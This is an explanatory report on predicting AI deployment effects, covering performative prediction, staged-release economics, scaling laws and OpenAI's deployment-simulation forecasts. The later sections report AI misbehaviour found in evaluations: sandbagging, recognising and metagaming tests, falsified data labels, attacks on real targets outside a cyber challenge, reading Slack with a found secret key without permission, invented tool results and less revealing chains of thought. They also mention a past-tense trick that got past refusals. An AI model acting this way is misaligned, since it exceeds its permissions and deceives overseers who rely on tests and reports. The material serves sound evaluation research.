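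The method depends on the straight line continuing beyond the data. Jones and colleagues checked it over at most three orders of magnitude, because checking it further would have meant generating millions or billions of queries. Forecasting from a thousand tests to a billion messages means extrapolating over six orders of magnitude. They expect the method to work at that scale, but they can't confirm this from their experiments. The forecasts also depend heavily on which ten queries happen to score highest. To use the method, someone must already have named the behaviour and written a way to detect it.

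The method also assumes that users will send the same mix of queries after release as the testers sent before it. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that adversaries may adapt to the model and that other users may use it in new settings. Someone who discovers the query that works one time in 60 can send it 60 times and then post the query online.

### When a release changes its own data

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) offers a way to model such reactions. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

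Let $\theta$ stand for the model's parameters, the numbers that training sets. In ordinary machine learning, the data come from a fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, the distribution that results from releasing model $\theta$. If the loss $\ell(Z;\theta)$ measures how wrong the model is about a case $Z$, the performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that its own release produces:

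$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

A model is performatively stable if retraining it on those data would give back the same model:

$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

Suppose that a model forecasts how many of every hundred patients with back pain will have a scan, and that doctors who see a high forecast order scans more readily. The model consists of a single number, its forecast $\theta$, and the average number of scans is $10 + \varepsilon\theta$, where $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly doctors respond. The developer minimises squared error, so at each update it sets the forecast to the latest average:

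$$\theta_{t+1} = 10 + \varepsilon\theta_t$$

If $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and the first forecast is 10, the next ones are 15, 17.5 and 18.75, and they approach 20. A forecast of 20 leads doctors to order 20 scans, so it is accurate and needs no correction. If $\varepsilon = 1.5$, the forecasts go from 10 to 25, 47.5 and 81.25, and under this formula they grow without limit.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

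$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the sensitivity of the data to the model. If two models are a distance of 1 apart, turning the data distribution produced by one into that produced by the other requires moving the cases by at most $\varepsilon$ on average. The constant $\gamma$ is a lower bound on how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point, and $\beta$ is an upper bound on how fast the slope of the loss changes when the model or the data change. For squared error, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are equal in this example, so the condition is $\varepsilon < 1$. Each update multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$, which is one half when $\varepsilon = 0.5$.

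The theorem doesn't cover large language models, whose losses are not convex in their parameters. Its guarantee also applies only when the condition holds. When the condition fails, retraining may diverge, but it may also settle. With $\varepsilon = 1.5$, for example, the real series would stop at 100, because at most 100 patients in every 100 can have a scan.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, recount that the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that publishing an economic forecast would always invalidate it. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that he was wrong in principle. If the outcome has a lowest and a highest possible value and varies continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast will come true after publication. Under these conditions, repeated revision of a forecast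 has a point where it can stop, and not every prediction defeats itself in the way Merton described.

Retraining may never settle if a small change in the forecast can make the outcome jump. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least one half and 1 if it is lower. No forecast comes true, and repeated retraining makes the forecast alternate between 0 and 1 forever. Something similar could happen if a navigation app sent every driver to whichever road had been empty the day before.

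A forecast can come true without being good for anyone. In the case that stops at 100, the model is perfectly accurate and every patient with back pain gets a scan. A stable model may not even have the lowest error by the developer's own measure. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. For one choice of numbers, retraining settles on a forecast of 75% heads, which is correct. A forecast of 83% is wrong, because it raises the true chance of heads only to 77%, but its average squared error is lower because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call reducing error by changing the outcome "steering", in contrast to "learning". A developer that judges a release only by the accuracy of its predictions could count making people more uniform as a success.

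### Known and unknown feedback

Feedback alone doesn't make effects unpredictable. A developer that knows $\varepsilon$ can solve for the stable forecast, $10/(1-\varepsilon)$, before release. If doctors respond with $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the developer can publish a forecast of 20 on the first day and be right.

A developer that doesn't know $\varepsilon$ can't learn it from old data, however large the sample. If doctors have never seen a forecast, their past orders average 10 scans whether $\varepsilon$ is 0 or 0.9. The developer has to release a forecast and observe how many scans doctors then order. If it publishes a forecast of 10 and then sees 15 scans, it can infer that $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, as long as orders rise linearly with the forecast and nothing else changed in the meantime.

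When feedback is strong, a small error in estimating it also causes a large error in the forecast. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.5 gives a stable forecast of 20, while 0.8 gives 50 and 0.9 gives 100. A developer that measured doctors' response to within 0.1 could therefore still be wrong about the result by a factor of two.

Real measurements of $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ are scarce. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, know of no dataset that records how a real population responded to a series of released models. Collecting one could be expensive or unethical, and it would cover only the models that somebody released. Researchers instead invent rules for how people respond, and often apply them to real data. With a good simulation of people's responses, a developer can run many rounds of retraining without releasing anything. Otherwise, each round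 may last until people adjust, which Kehrenberg and colleagues estimate takes hours for drivers with a navigation app and possibly years for loan applicants. They know of no solution for cases where people adjust slowly.

The framework compares models only with each other, which limits its use for release decisions. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that the framework doesn't include the case where nobody deploys a model, so it can't be used to define the effect of deployment. The scan example avoids this problem by assuming that doctors with no forecast behave like doctors who see a forecast of zero.

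The basic framework also has no memory: releasing the same model always produces the same data, whatever came before. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) studies a population in which the past does matter. People either do a task themselves or use AI, and they tend to copy whoever is more successful. Their skills improve with practice and decay when they rely on AI. Two populations with the same share of AI users and the same average skill can end up in opposite states, depending on whether the skilled people are among the users. A period of low prices can also leave the population dependent on AI after prices have risen again. These results come from a mathematical model rather than observations of workers, but if skills do erode in this way, withdrawing an AI model would not restore the situation before its release.

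### What waiting is worth

A developer that may be unable to undo a release has a reason to wait. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the economist Claude Henry, in work from the same year, analysed such decisions and identified a benefit of waiting that is now called quasi-option value. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying a commitment to an irreversible action. It exists only if the future is uncertain, the action is hard to undo, and there is a chance to learn more.

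Suppose a model would bring a gain of 10 in each of two periods and has a 30% chance of being harmful. A harmful model causes damage of 60 in the second period if people are using it then, regardless of when it was released. Gains and harms are in the same units and are proportional to the scale of use. The developer cares about the average result and weights both periods equally. Learning whether the model is harmful and withdrawing it have no direct cost. No rival will release a similar model. In every case below where the developer learns whether the model is harmful, it learns this with certainty before the second period begins.

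| Plan | First period | Second period if safe | Second period if harmful | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release that nobody can undo | 10 | 10 | 10 − 60 = −50 | 2 |
| Wait, and learn whether the model is harmful | 0 | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Full release that the developer can undo, with learning | 10 | 10 | 0 | 17 |
| 10% release that reveals the harm | 1 | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| 10% release that reveals nothing, then stop | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

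The irreversible release has a positive expected value, so it is better than never releasing the model. Waiting is better still, because it avoids the harm and gives up only the first period's gain. This advantage comes entirely from learning. If the developer learned nothing, releasing in the second period would be worth $10 - 0.3 \times 60 = -8$, so the developer would never release the model and waiting would be worth 0.

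If the chance of harm is 20%, waiting and releasing irreversibly are both worth 8. Releasing at once is better when the chance is smaller, and irreversible release has a negative value when the chance is above one third. The option to wait therefore changes the decision only between 20% and one third, where releasing has a positive value but waiting is worth more.

Being able to undo the release is worth more than waiting. Even a developer that learned nothing could collect the first gain of 10 and withdraw the model before any harm occurred, and learning adds another 7. The total is 17 only if withdrawal undoes everything. If people have lost their skills or a clinic has closed its telephone line before the withdrawal, the value is between 2 and 17.

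### Learning by waiting and learning by use

The figure of 7 assumes that the developer will certainly discover the harm while the model sits unused. Suppose instead that testing uncovers a harmful model with probability $\lambda$, and that the developer releases the model if testing finds nothing. Waiting is then worth

$$7 - 15(1-\lambda)$$

This exceeds the irreversible release's value of 2 only if $\lambda$ is above two thirds. A developer should therefore ask how likely its tests are to find the harm before deciding that more testing time is worth the delay.

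Arrow and Fisher assumed that information would arrive with time whether or not anyone acted, which Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, called "independent learning". Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) carry this assumption over to AI in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one but may bring a disaster, after which some sectors cannot switch back. If the chance that a disaster will ever come is $\mu$, and an existing danger would show itself at a rate $\lambda$ per year, then each year without a disaster lowers $\mu$:

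$$\frac{d\mu}{dt} = -\lambda\mu(1-\mu)$$

In their numerical example, the chance of a disaster starts at 20%, and the danger, if it exists, would take 20 years on average to appear. By this equation, the chance falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and 3% after 40. They also assume that half of the affected sectors would be unable to switch back, and that damage would range from one to five times a sector's output. Under these assumptions, it is best to adopt the technology slowly at first and reach full adoption after about 40 years. If the new technology grows at 3.8% a year instead of 2.6%, full adoption should take almost 60 years, because a more capable technology also does more damage when it goes wrong. Private firms adopt too quickly in this model because they bear only part of the damage.

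The exact number of years means little because the inputs are very uncertain, as Acemoglu and Lensman stress. The case for gradual adoption is more robust, but it assumes that people can learn about a technology without using it. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses of a technology before it is fully rolled out.

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) models adoption over two periods. The chance of discovering a harm equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI, so nobody learns anything by waiting. If adoption is reversible, learning becomes a reason to adopt faster. Even a planner who expects AI to do more harm than good may want full adoption in the first period to find out whether it is harmful. If adoption is irreversible, an optimistic planner should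 slow down, while a pessimistic one may still want some early adoption to gain information. If the learning happens in a laboratory instead, the reason to speed up disappears.

Gans's assumption changes the value of the small release in the table. A 10% release was worth 8 because it was certain to reveal the harm and the developer could withdraw it in time. If the trial users could not stop using the model, its value would fall to 6.5. If a 10% release has only a 10% chance of revealing the harm, as in Gans's model, a trial that reveals no harm lowers the risk only from 30% to about 28%. That is still too high to justify a full release, so the trial doesn't change the decision and is worth 1. In this example, a small release is better than an immediate irreversible one only if it has more than a 60% chance of revealing the harm.

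For failures in individual conversations, the number of messages matters more than the share of users. The dangerous answer in the earlier example occurs once in ten million messages. If a full release would bring a billion messages, a 1% release would bring ten million, which gives a 63% chance of at least one failure. A 10% release makes at least one failure almost certain. The developer still has to notice it, which may be difficult if the harm happens after the conversation has ended.

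The calculation changes if the harm can be detected only at full scale. A trial in one town may show how patients use a chatbot but not what happens when every insurer in the country relies on it. The small release is then worth 1, less than the 2 from releasing at once. The value of 1 assumes that the developer ends the trial after the first period, as it should if the trial users face their share of a hidden harm. If the harm does not occur at all below full scale, the developer can safely continue the trial, which raises its total value to 2.

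A full release is still only slightly better than doing nothing in the example, and it would be worse if the chance of harm were above one third. But a developer can justify a staged release only if it has reason to think that the early stages will reveal the harms that matter. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* recommends more small-scale experiments as an alternative to pausing AI development, and this advice is much stronger for failures in single conversations than for effects on whole institutions.

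Some harms take both time and widespread use to appear. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm that learns from both, and that cannot reduce the scale of a technology once it has increased it. The regulator in this model can set an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the firm may scale up in each period and changes as new information arrives. This policy gives the best guaranteed result whatever the firm privately knows, and for a broad range of ways in which its interests may differ from society's. If there are finitely many possible scales, it is also the only such policy that the regulator would never have a reason to abandon later. The regulator must be able to observe and enforce the scale of use, which it can't do for a model whose weights anyone can download. It also needs to know how likely its sources of information are to reveal a danger, and it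 may not know this for a new kind of harm.

A staged release also needs a developer that is willing to stop. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models companies choosing whether to adopt AI now, run a pilot or wait, cites a warning from earlier research that a sequence of decisions is an option only if the decision-maker has a credible right to act later, a limit on its losses, and a real choice to make at that point. A developer that has already promised its investors a full launch may have no such choice. In the worked example, a 10% release followed by a full release regardless of the trial's results is worth −7.

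## Do pre-release measurements predict how a released model behaves?

Before training a model, a developer can estimate how capable it will be from the computing power planned for training. After training, the developer can test the model to estimate how often it will misbehave. Both estimates concern the model's outputs, which are the easiest of the four levels of effect to predict.

### Predicting abilities from scale

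A language model learns by predicting the next word in a large body of text. Its loss on each word is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. As developers use more computing power and data, the average loss falls along a smooth curve called a scaling law. Researchers can fit this curve to small models and use it to predict the loss of a much larger model before training it.

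In 2022, Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic pointed out in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that particular abilities did not improve smoothly as models grew. Some appeared suddenly, and developers could not list in advance what people would ask a model to do or what it would produce. A company could have reason to build a larger model because it was confident the model would be better overall, without knowing which abilities would improve.

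Part of the surprise comes from how tests turn probabilities into scores. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied five families of models on twelve multiple-choice tests. They started with the probability that a model gives to the correct answer out of everything it could write. They then rescaled the probabilities of the listed answers to add up to one, and marked the model right if the correct answer had the highest probability. On a science test called ARC Challenge, the original log probability had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of the questions. After the rescaling, this was true of only about 40%, and marking each answer right or wrong weakened the relationship further.

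Whether a model gets a multiple-choice question right depends on the probability it gives each wrong answer as well as the correct one, so a model can improve its loss on the correct answer and still get the question wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small model gives the correct answer to a four-choice question a probability of 0.4 and each wrong answer 0.2. It gets the question right. A larger model gives the correct answer 0.45 but gives one of the wrong answers 0.5, so it gets the question wrong even though its loss on the correct answer is lower.

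Forecasting the score therefore requires predicting the probability of each wrong answer to each question. Averaging over many questions doesn't remove the problem, because the shifts in these probabilities don't cancel out. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong answers tend to rise together as compute increases, so such forecasts may be possible. But among questions where the correct answer had the same probability, the probability of wrong answers varied by several orders of magnitude.

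Forecasts of benchmark scores have since improved. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fits accuracy directly to the training budget, without using the loss, and this works well on several popular benchmarks. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) also accounts for how much text the model receives along with the question. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to predict a model's later accuracy from its accuracy earlier in training. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard S-shaped curve. One reason for the improvement is that accuracy on some tasks levels off or falls as models grow, and no single formula captures all these patterns.

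An error of two percentage points is small enough for most planning. But this method needs the early part of the curve, so it suits abilities that somebody is already measuring. Developers can also change a model's scores a great deal through post-training, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) accounts for this by estimating the upper range of scores that models reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. This helps developers who are about to publish a model's weights, since other people may post-train the model better than they did.

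A developer deciding whether to release a model can test the finished model instead of forecasting its scores. The developer then has to work out what the scores imply about real use.

### The evaluation gap

The evaluation gap is the difference between pre-release test results and what happens in real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes it to three limits of current testing.

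Many tests do not measure what they are meant to measure. A model can often find the right answer to a multiple-choice question through a shortcut, which inflates its score. Scores can also be too low. GPT-5.5 got a low score for hateful content in its pre-release tests, but OpenAI found that the cause was requests to translate such content, which its policies allow. In experiments, models have also underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

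Even a sound test may be a poor predictor of how a model behaves in use. In one study the report describes, models trained to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores hardly changed. The researchers found these errors by testing the models, so a developer who thought to run the same test could have found them before release. This example therefore doesn't support the report's conclusion that some harms appear only after release. In the report's other example, which is closer to real use, medical models with strong benchmark scores still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions.

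Testers also can't anticipate every way a model may fail. For example, some models that refused a harmful request would answer it when the user rephrased it in the past tense. Developers can test for each trick once they know about it, but users will keep finding others.

### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. To measure how easily a model can tell, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in the OpenAI paper *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, gave GPT-5.2 records of its own sessions and asked whether each came from a real user or an evaluation. It classified at least 98.9% of the sessions from every group of traditional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. It recognised the tests mostly by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request to produce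 a file called solution.py.

A model that can recognize a test when asked may not think about being tested otherwise, so researchers check its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. In alignment tests, which check whether a model pursues goals its developers would reject, GPT-5.2 explicitly mentioned being tested in its reasoning in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples, depending on the test, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. It reasoned about how someone might grade or monitor it, which is known as metagaming, in 62% to 76% of alignment-test samples and 0.12% of real conversations.

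Newer models more often mention that they are being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the evaluation group Apollo Research found such remarks in 41% of Astra's test samples, compared with 28% for GPT-5.5 at the same level of reasoning effort. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo, which had only three days for testing, concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way, because the model recognised the tests so often.

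Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse than it would in real use. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulated environment. When the instructions did not mention whether internet access was allowed, Astra attacked targets outside the challenge, such as open-source software projects, in 60 of 499 samples. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. In its reasoning, Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If it attacks only when it has correctly concluded that the targets are fake, the test exaggerates the danger. The institute doesn't yet know whether Astra attacks only in those cases, and it warns that other companies' models have described parts of real environments as simulated before doing harm. Testers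 therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness just by assuming that a released model will behave somewhat worse than it did in the tests.

### How deployment simulation works

OpenAI's deployment simulation method starts from real conversations, which removes many of the clues a model could use to recognize a test. Williams and colleagues describe five steps for estimating how a new model will behave if it replaces the current one.

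1. The developer takes a uniform random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with Y. It keeps each conversation up to that message and discards the rest.
2. Model X writes the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those of the real service.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that the developer hasn't seen before.
4. The developer adds any new kinds to its list, fixes a way of grading each kind on the list, and counts how often each one occurs. These rates are the forecast.
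5. After release, the developer grades real conversations with X in the same way and compares the results with the forecast.

For example, a woman may have told the symptom chatbot's old model in March that her chest felt tight. In May, the developer has the new model answer the same message, and a grader checks the answer, but nobody sends it to her.

Let $r_c(X)$ be the share of released model X's replies that show misbehaviour $c$, and let $r_c(X \to Y)$ be the share when X answers messages that people wrote to Y. The method uses $r_c(X \to Y)$ to estimate $r_c(X)$.

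The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All came from the "Thinking" versions of these models, and from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers removed identifying information and excluded business customers, API use, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. The results therefore don't cover questions about uploaded medical records, for example, or embarrassing questions that people ask in temporary chats.

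The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as hate, help with self-harm, or encouraging a user to become emotionally dependent on the model. The other nine mostly concerned honesty, such as inventing the results of a tool or falsely claiming to have finished a task. An AI grader, GPT-5 Thinking, decided whether each reply belonged to a category, so the rates measure how often it flagged replies.

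They compared the method with two simpler ones. One was OpenAI's usual set of tests, called Challenging Prompts, which consists of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. The other assumed that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind; those for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. The team registered a first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then improved the simulation and registered a new set on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

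### How accurate the forecasts were

The simplest thing to predict is whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues could compare the simulation with the hard prompts in 13 cases where the real rate of a kind of harmful content had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 cases (92%), and the hard prompts in seven (54%). Three of the hard prompts' six misses were on extremism, where neither the old model nor the new one had failed any of the prompts, so they gave no prediction. Across all 20 categories, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes at least this large.

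However, a developer can't know before release which rates will change a lot. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the hard prompts were right in 16, a much smaller gap than in the headline figures.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) also predicted the rates themselves, with a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or about 7 in 100,000. Across 60 forecasts, the correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But the most common misbehaviour was more than a hundred times as frequent as the rarest, so anyone who knew roughly which ones were common would also get a high correlation.

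The simulation forecast GPT-5.4's rates about as well as assuming no change from GPT-5.2. It gave the better forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Many rates hardly changed, so assuming no change was nearly right for them, while the simulation added errors.

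The table shows seven of the 20 categories, with rates per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
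| Stating facts its own reasoning treats as false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for tool results was very good, whereas a developer that assumed no change would have missed a threefold increase in a fairly common form of dishonesty. The forecast for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while presenting this as a search, was too low by a factor of 21. It suggested that OpenAI had nearly eliminated the problem, when its rate had tripled. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

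The overall comparison depends heavily on a few categories. The researchers scored each forecast by how improbable it made the real count, so large misses in common misbehaviours matter most. The simulation would have beaten the assumption of no change if false facts were excluded, but would have lost by about two and a half times as much as it did if tool results were excluded. Twenty categories from one release are too few to show which method is better on average.

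The evidence that the forecasts outperform the hard prompts is also weaker for the rates than for the directions. The forecasts registered before the release did not significantly outperform the hard prompts ($p = 0.13$, meaning that a lead at least this large would arise by chance about 13% of the time if the methods were equally good). The improved forecasts did ($p = 0.006$), but $p$ rose to 0.047 after the researchers corrected a mistake that had made the hard prompts look worse than they were. Because they made this correction after seeing the outcomes, they don't count the result as confirmation.

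The audit in the third step is meant to catch misbehaviour that nobody has thought to measure. OpenAI had no test for calculator hacking when it first appeared in GPT-5.1. When the researchers later ran their audit on a simulation of GPT-5.1's release, it found the behaviour. This is encouraging, but it is only one case, and the behaviour was fairly common. For GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted that no new kind of misalignment would occur in more than about 0.003% of real conversations, and their audit after release found none. A behaviour at that threshold would appear about 20 times in 700,000 conversations. The researchers assumed that the audit would catch anything that appeared at least ten times, but it can do so only if it recognises the behaviour as misbehaviour.

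### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation is unrealistic, or because people send the new model different messages from those they sent the old one. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on conversations that users had already had with GPT-5.4 itself. Since their forecasts started from conversations with GPT-5.2, the error for each category splits into two factors:

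$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}$$

The left side is the forecast divided by the real rate. On the right, $r(5.4 \to 5.2)/r(5.4 \to 5.4)$ compares two simulations that differ only in which conversations they start from, so it measures the effect of changed messages. The factor $r(5.4 \to 5.4)/r(5.4)$ compares a simulation of GPT-5.4 with the real service, so it measures how unrealistic the simulation is. If changed messages halve the forecast and an unrealistic simulation doubles it, the two errors cancel and the forecast is right by luck.

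Most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came from the simulation. With a perfectly realistic simulation, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the simulation errors came mainly from a difference between the software they used to generate replies and the software behind ChatGPT. They have since corrected this difference.

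This result favours the planning view, because engineers can fix a simulation but can't stop users from changing their behaviour. However, the researchers measured GPT-5.4's traffic only between 7 and 21 days after its release, so they would have missed slower changes, such as people starting to trust a chatbot with their symptoms after six months. GPT-5.4 was also a fairly small step from GPT-5.2, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would work for a new model that could suddenly do much more.

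What people ask varies over time, even with a single model. The rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more from week to week within one release than from one release to the next, although the largest changes were between releases. OpenAI was also adjusting its instructions to the models during those weeks, so changes in what users asked may not explain all of the variation. The researchers now think that sampling only the most recent conversations may be better than sampling several weeks' worth.

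Replaying real conversations solved much of the problem of evaluation awareness. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real ones. Its rates of metagaming and of explicit remarks about being tested in the simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real ones.

### Agents that use tools

Simulation is harder for agents, which act through software tools. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and each result depends on files and services that have changed since the original session. Testing an unreleased model on live systems would be more realistic, but it could cause the harms the test is meant to predict, such as leaked data or deleted files.

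OpenAI's solution is to have another language model simulate the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff had used the coding agent Codex. To make the responses realistic, they gave the second model the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to some services. An AI judge then compared a real session with a simulated one and chose which was real. It picked the simulated session 11.6% of the time when the second model had none of these aids, and 49.5% of the time, close to chance, when it had all of them.

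OpenAI used the method again before releasing GPT-6 Astra, on 54,218 internal coding tasks. OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 sessions for Astra and 73 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for serious misbehaviour, meaning actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to. In one flagged session, a member of staff asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a secret key in a running service and used the key to read Slack messages without asking permission. Astra did better than Sol overall but received more flags for searching for passwords and other credentials.

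These simulations were less convincing than those in the earlier study. The AI judge picked the simulated session 42.6% of the time. Astra suggested in its reasoning that it was being tested in 9.6% of sessions, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. When OpenAI counted only tasks where neither model's reasoning mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, so the suspicions it expressed don't explain the improvement. OpenAI treats the comparison mainly as evidence about internal deployment, since outside customers use the agent differently.

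The bank Nubank uses a more modest form of simulation to screen new versions of its customer-service agents. According to *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), its engineers can run 100 simulated conversations in under ten minutes. These runs have caught failed tool calls and a faulty server setting before any customer encountered them. The bank still bases its release decisions on what happens to real customers. It uses the simulation to guide development, which doesn't require reproducing real use perfectly. A simulation meant only to catch mistakes early can be far less accurate than one meant to forecast how often a behavior will occur.

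### What replayed conversations leave out

Deployment simulation can't find failures that are too rare to appear in the sample. OpenAI's floor is about one failure in 200,000 messages. It sampled close to that many conversations from each earlier model, so a failure at that rate would be expected to appear about once. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting the estimate for the oversampling. That should help with rare failures in familiar kinds of conversation, but not with failures that depend on a new feature, because no past conversation used it.

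The method also depends on its grader, which has to read the model's chain of thought to detect some kinds of misbehaviour, such as knowingly stating false facts. If a future model's reasoning no longer reveals what it is doing, the grader will miss this misbehaviour both in the simulation and after release. The forecast would then match the measured rate even though both were wrong, so checking forecasts against real traffic wouldn't reveal the error. OpenAI has already found that Astra's chain of thought was less likely than Sol's to include incriminating information.

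The method holds past use fixed, so it misses any change in use caused by the new model's release. It also stops after one reply, before the user can respond. In early experiments, the researchers simulated more turns, but this didn't meaningfully improve their estimates. This suggests that one reply is enough to estimate the average rates they tracked, but it doesn't show how a person changes over months of conversations.

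Even a perfect forecast of the model's replies would give only $p$, the share of emergencies that the chatbot misses, in the earlier formula $N \cdot p \cdot q$. An accurate, polite reply that leads someone to stay at home counts as a success both in the simulation and when OpenAI checks the forecast against real traffic. Measuring how replies affect what people do requires trials with people.

### Grading the forecasters

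OpenAI chose the categories, ran the simulation and graded its own forecasts. Other researchers can't repeat the work exactly because they don't have the conversations of OpenAI's users. Williams and colleagues therefore tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose participants had agreed to publication. Forecasts based on 100,000 of these conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

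Such old conversations work surprisingly well, apparently because the rates depend a good deal on the model itself and only partly on exactly what people ask. Independent researchers can therefore make rough forecasts, at least for chatbots. They usually can't see a model's chain of thought, though. Without it, the average error for the honesty and alignment categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, but this difference may be due to chance.

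*Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, a 2024 proposal by the governance researcher Alan Chan, suggests testing how well developers can predict their models' behaviour, as well as testing the models. In a "prediction evaluation", the developer sees the results of some tests and predicts the results of others without running them. A judge then runs the remaining tests and grades the predictions. The idea is that a developer that can't predict how its model will do on a few more tests probably can't predict how the model will behave in the world.

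Chan imagines a regulator that must approve risky models before release. The regulator prepares a wider set of tasks of the same type as the tests a developer has submitted, and describes them to the developer. The developer then predicts whether the model will succeed at each task, working in a monitored room where it can't run the model on them. If the predictions are little better than chance, the regulator might ask for more tests, demand closer monitoring after release, or block the release until the predictions improve.

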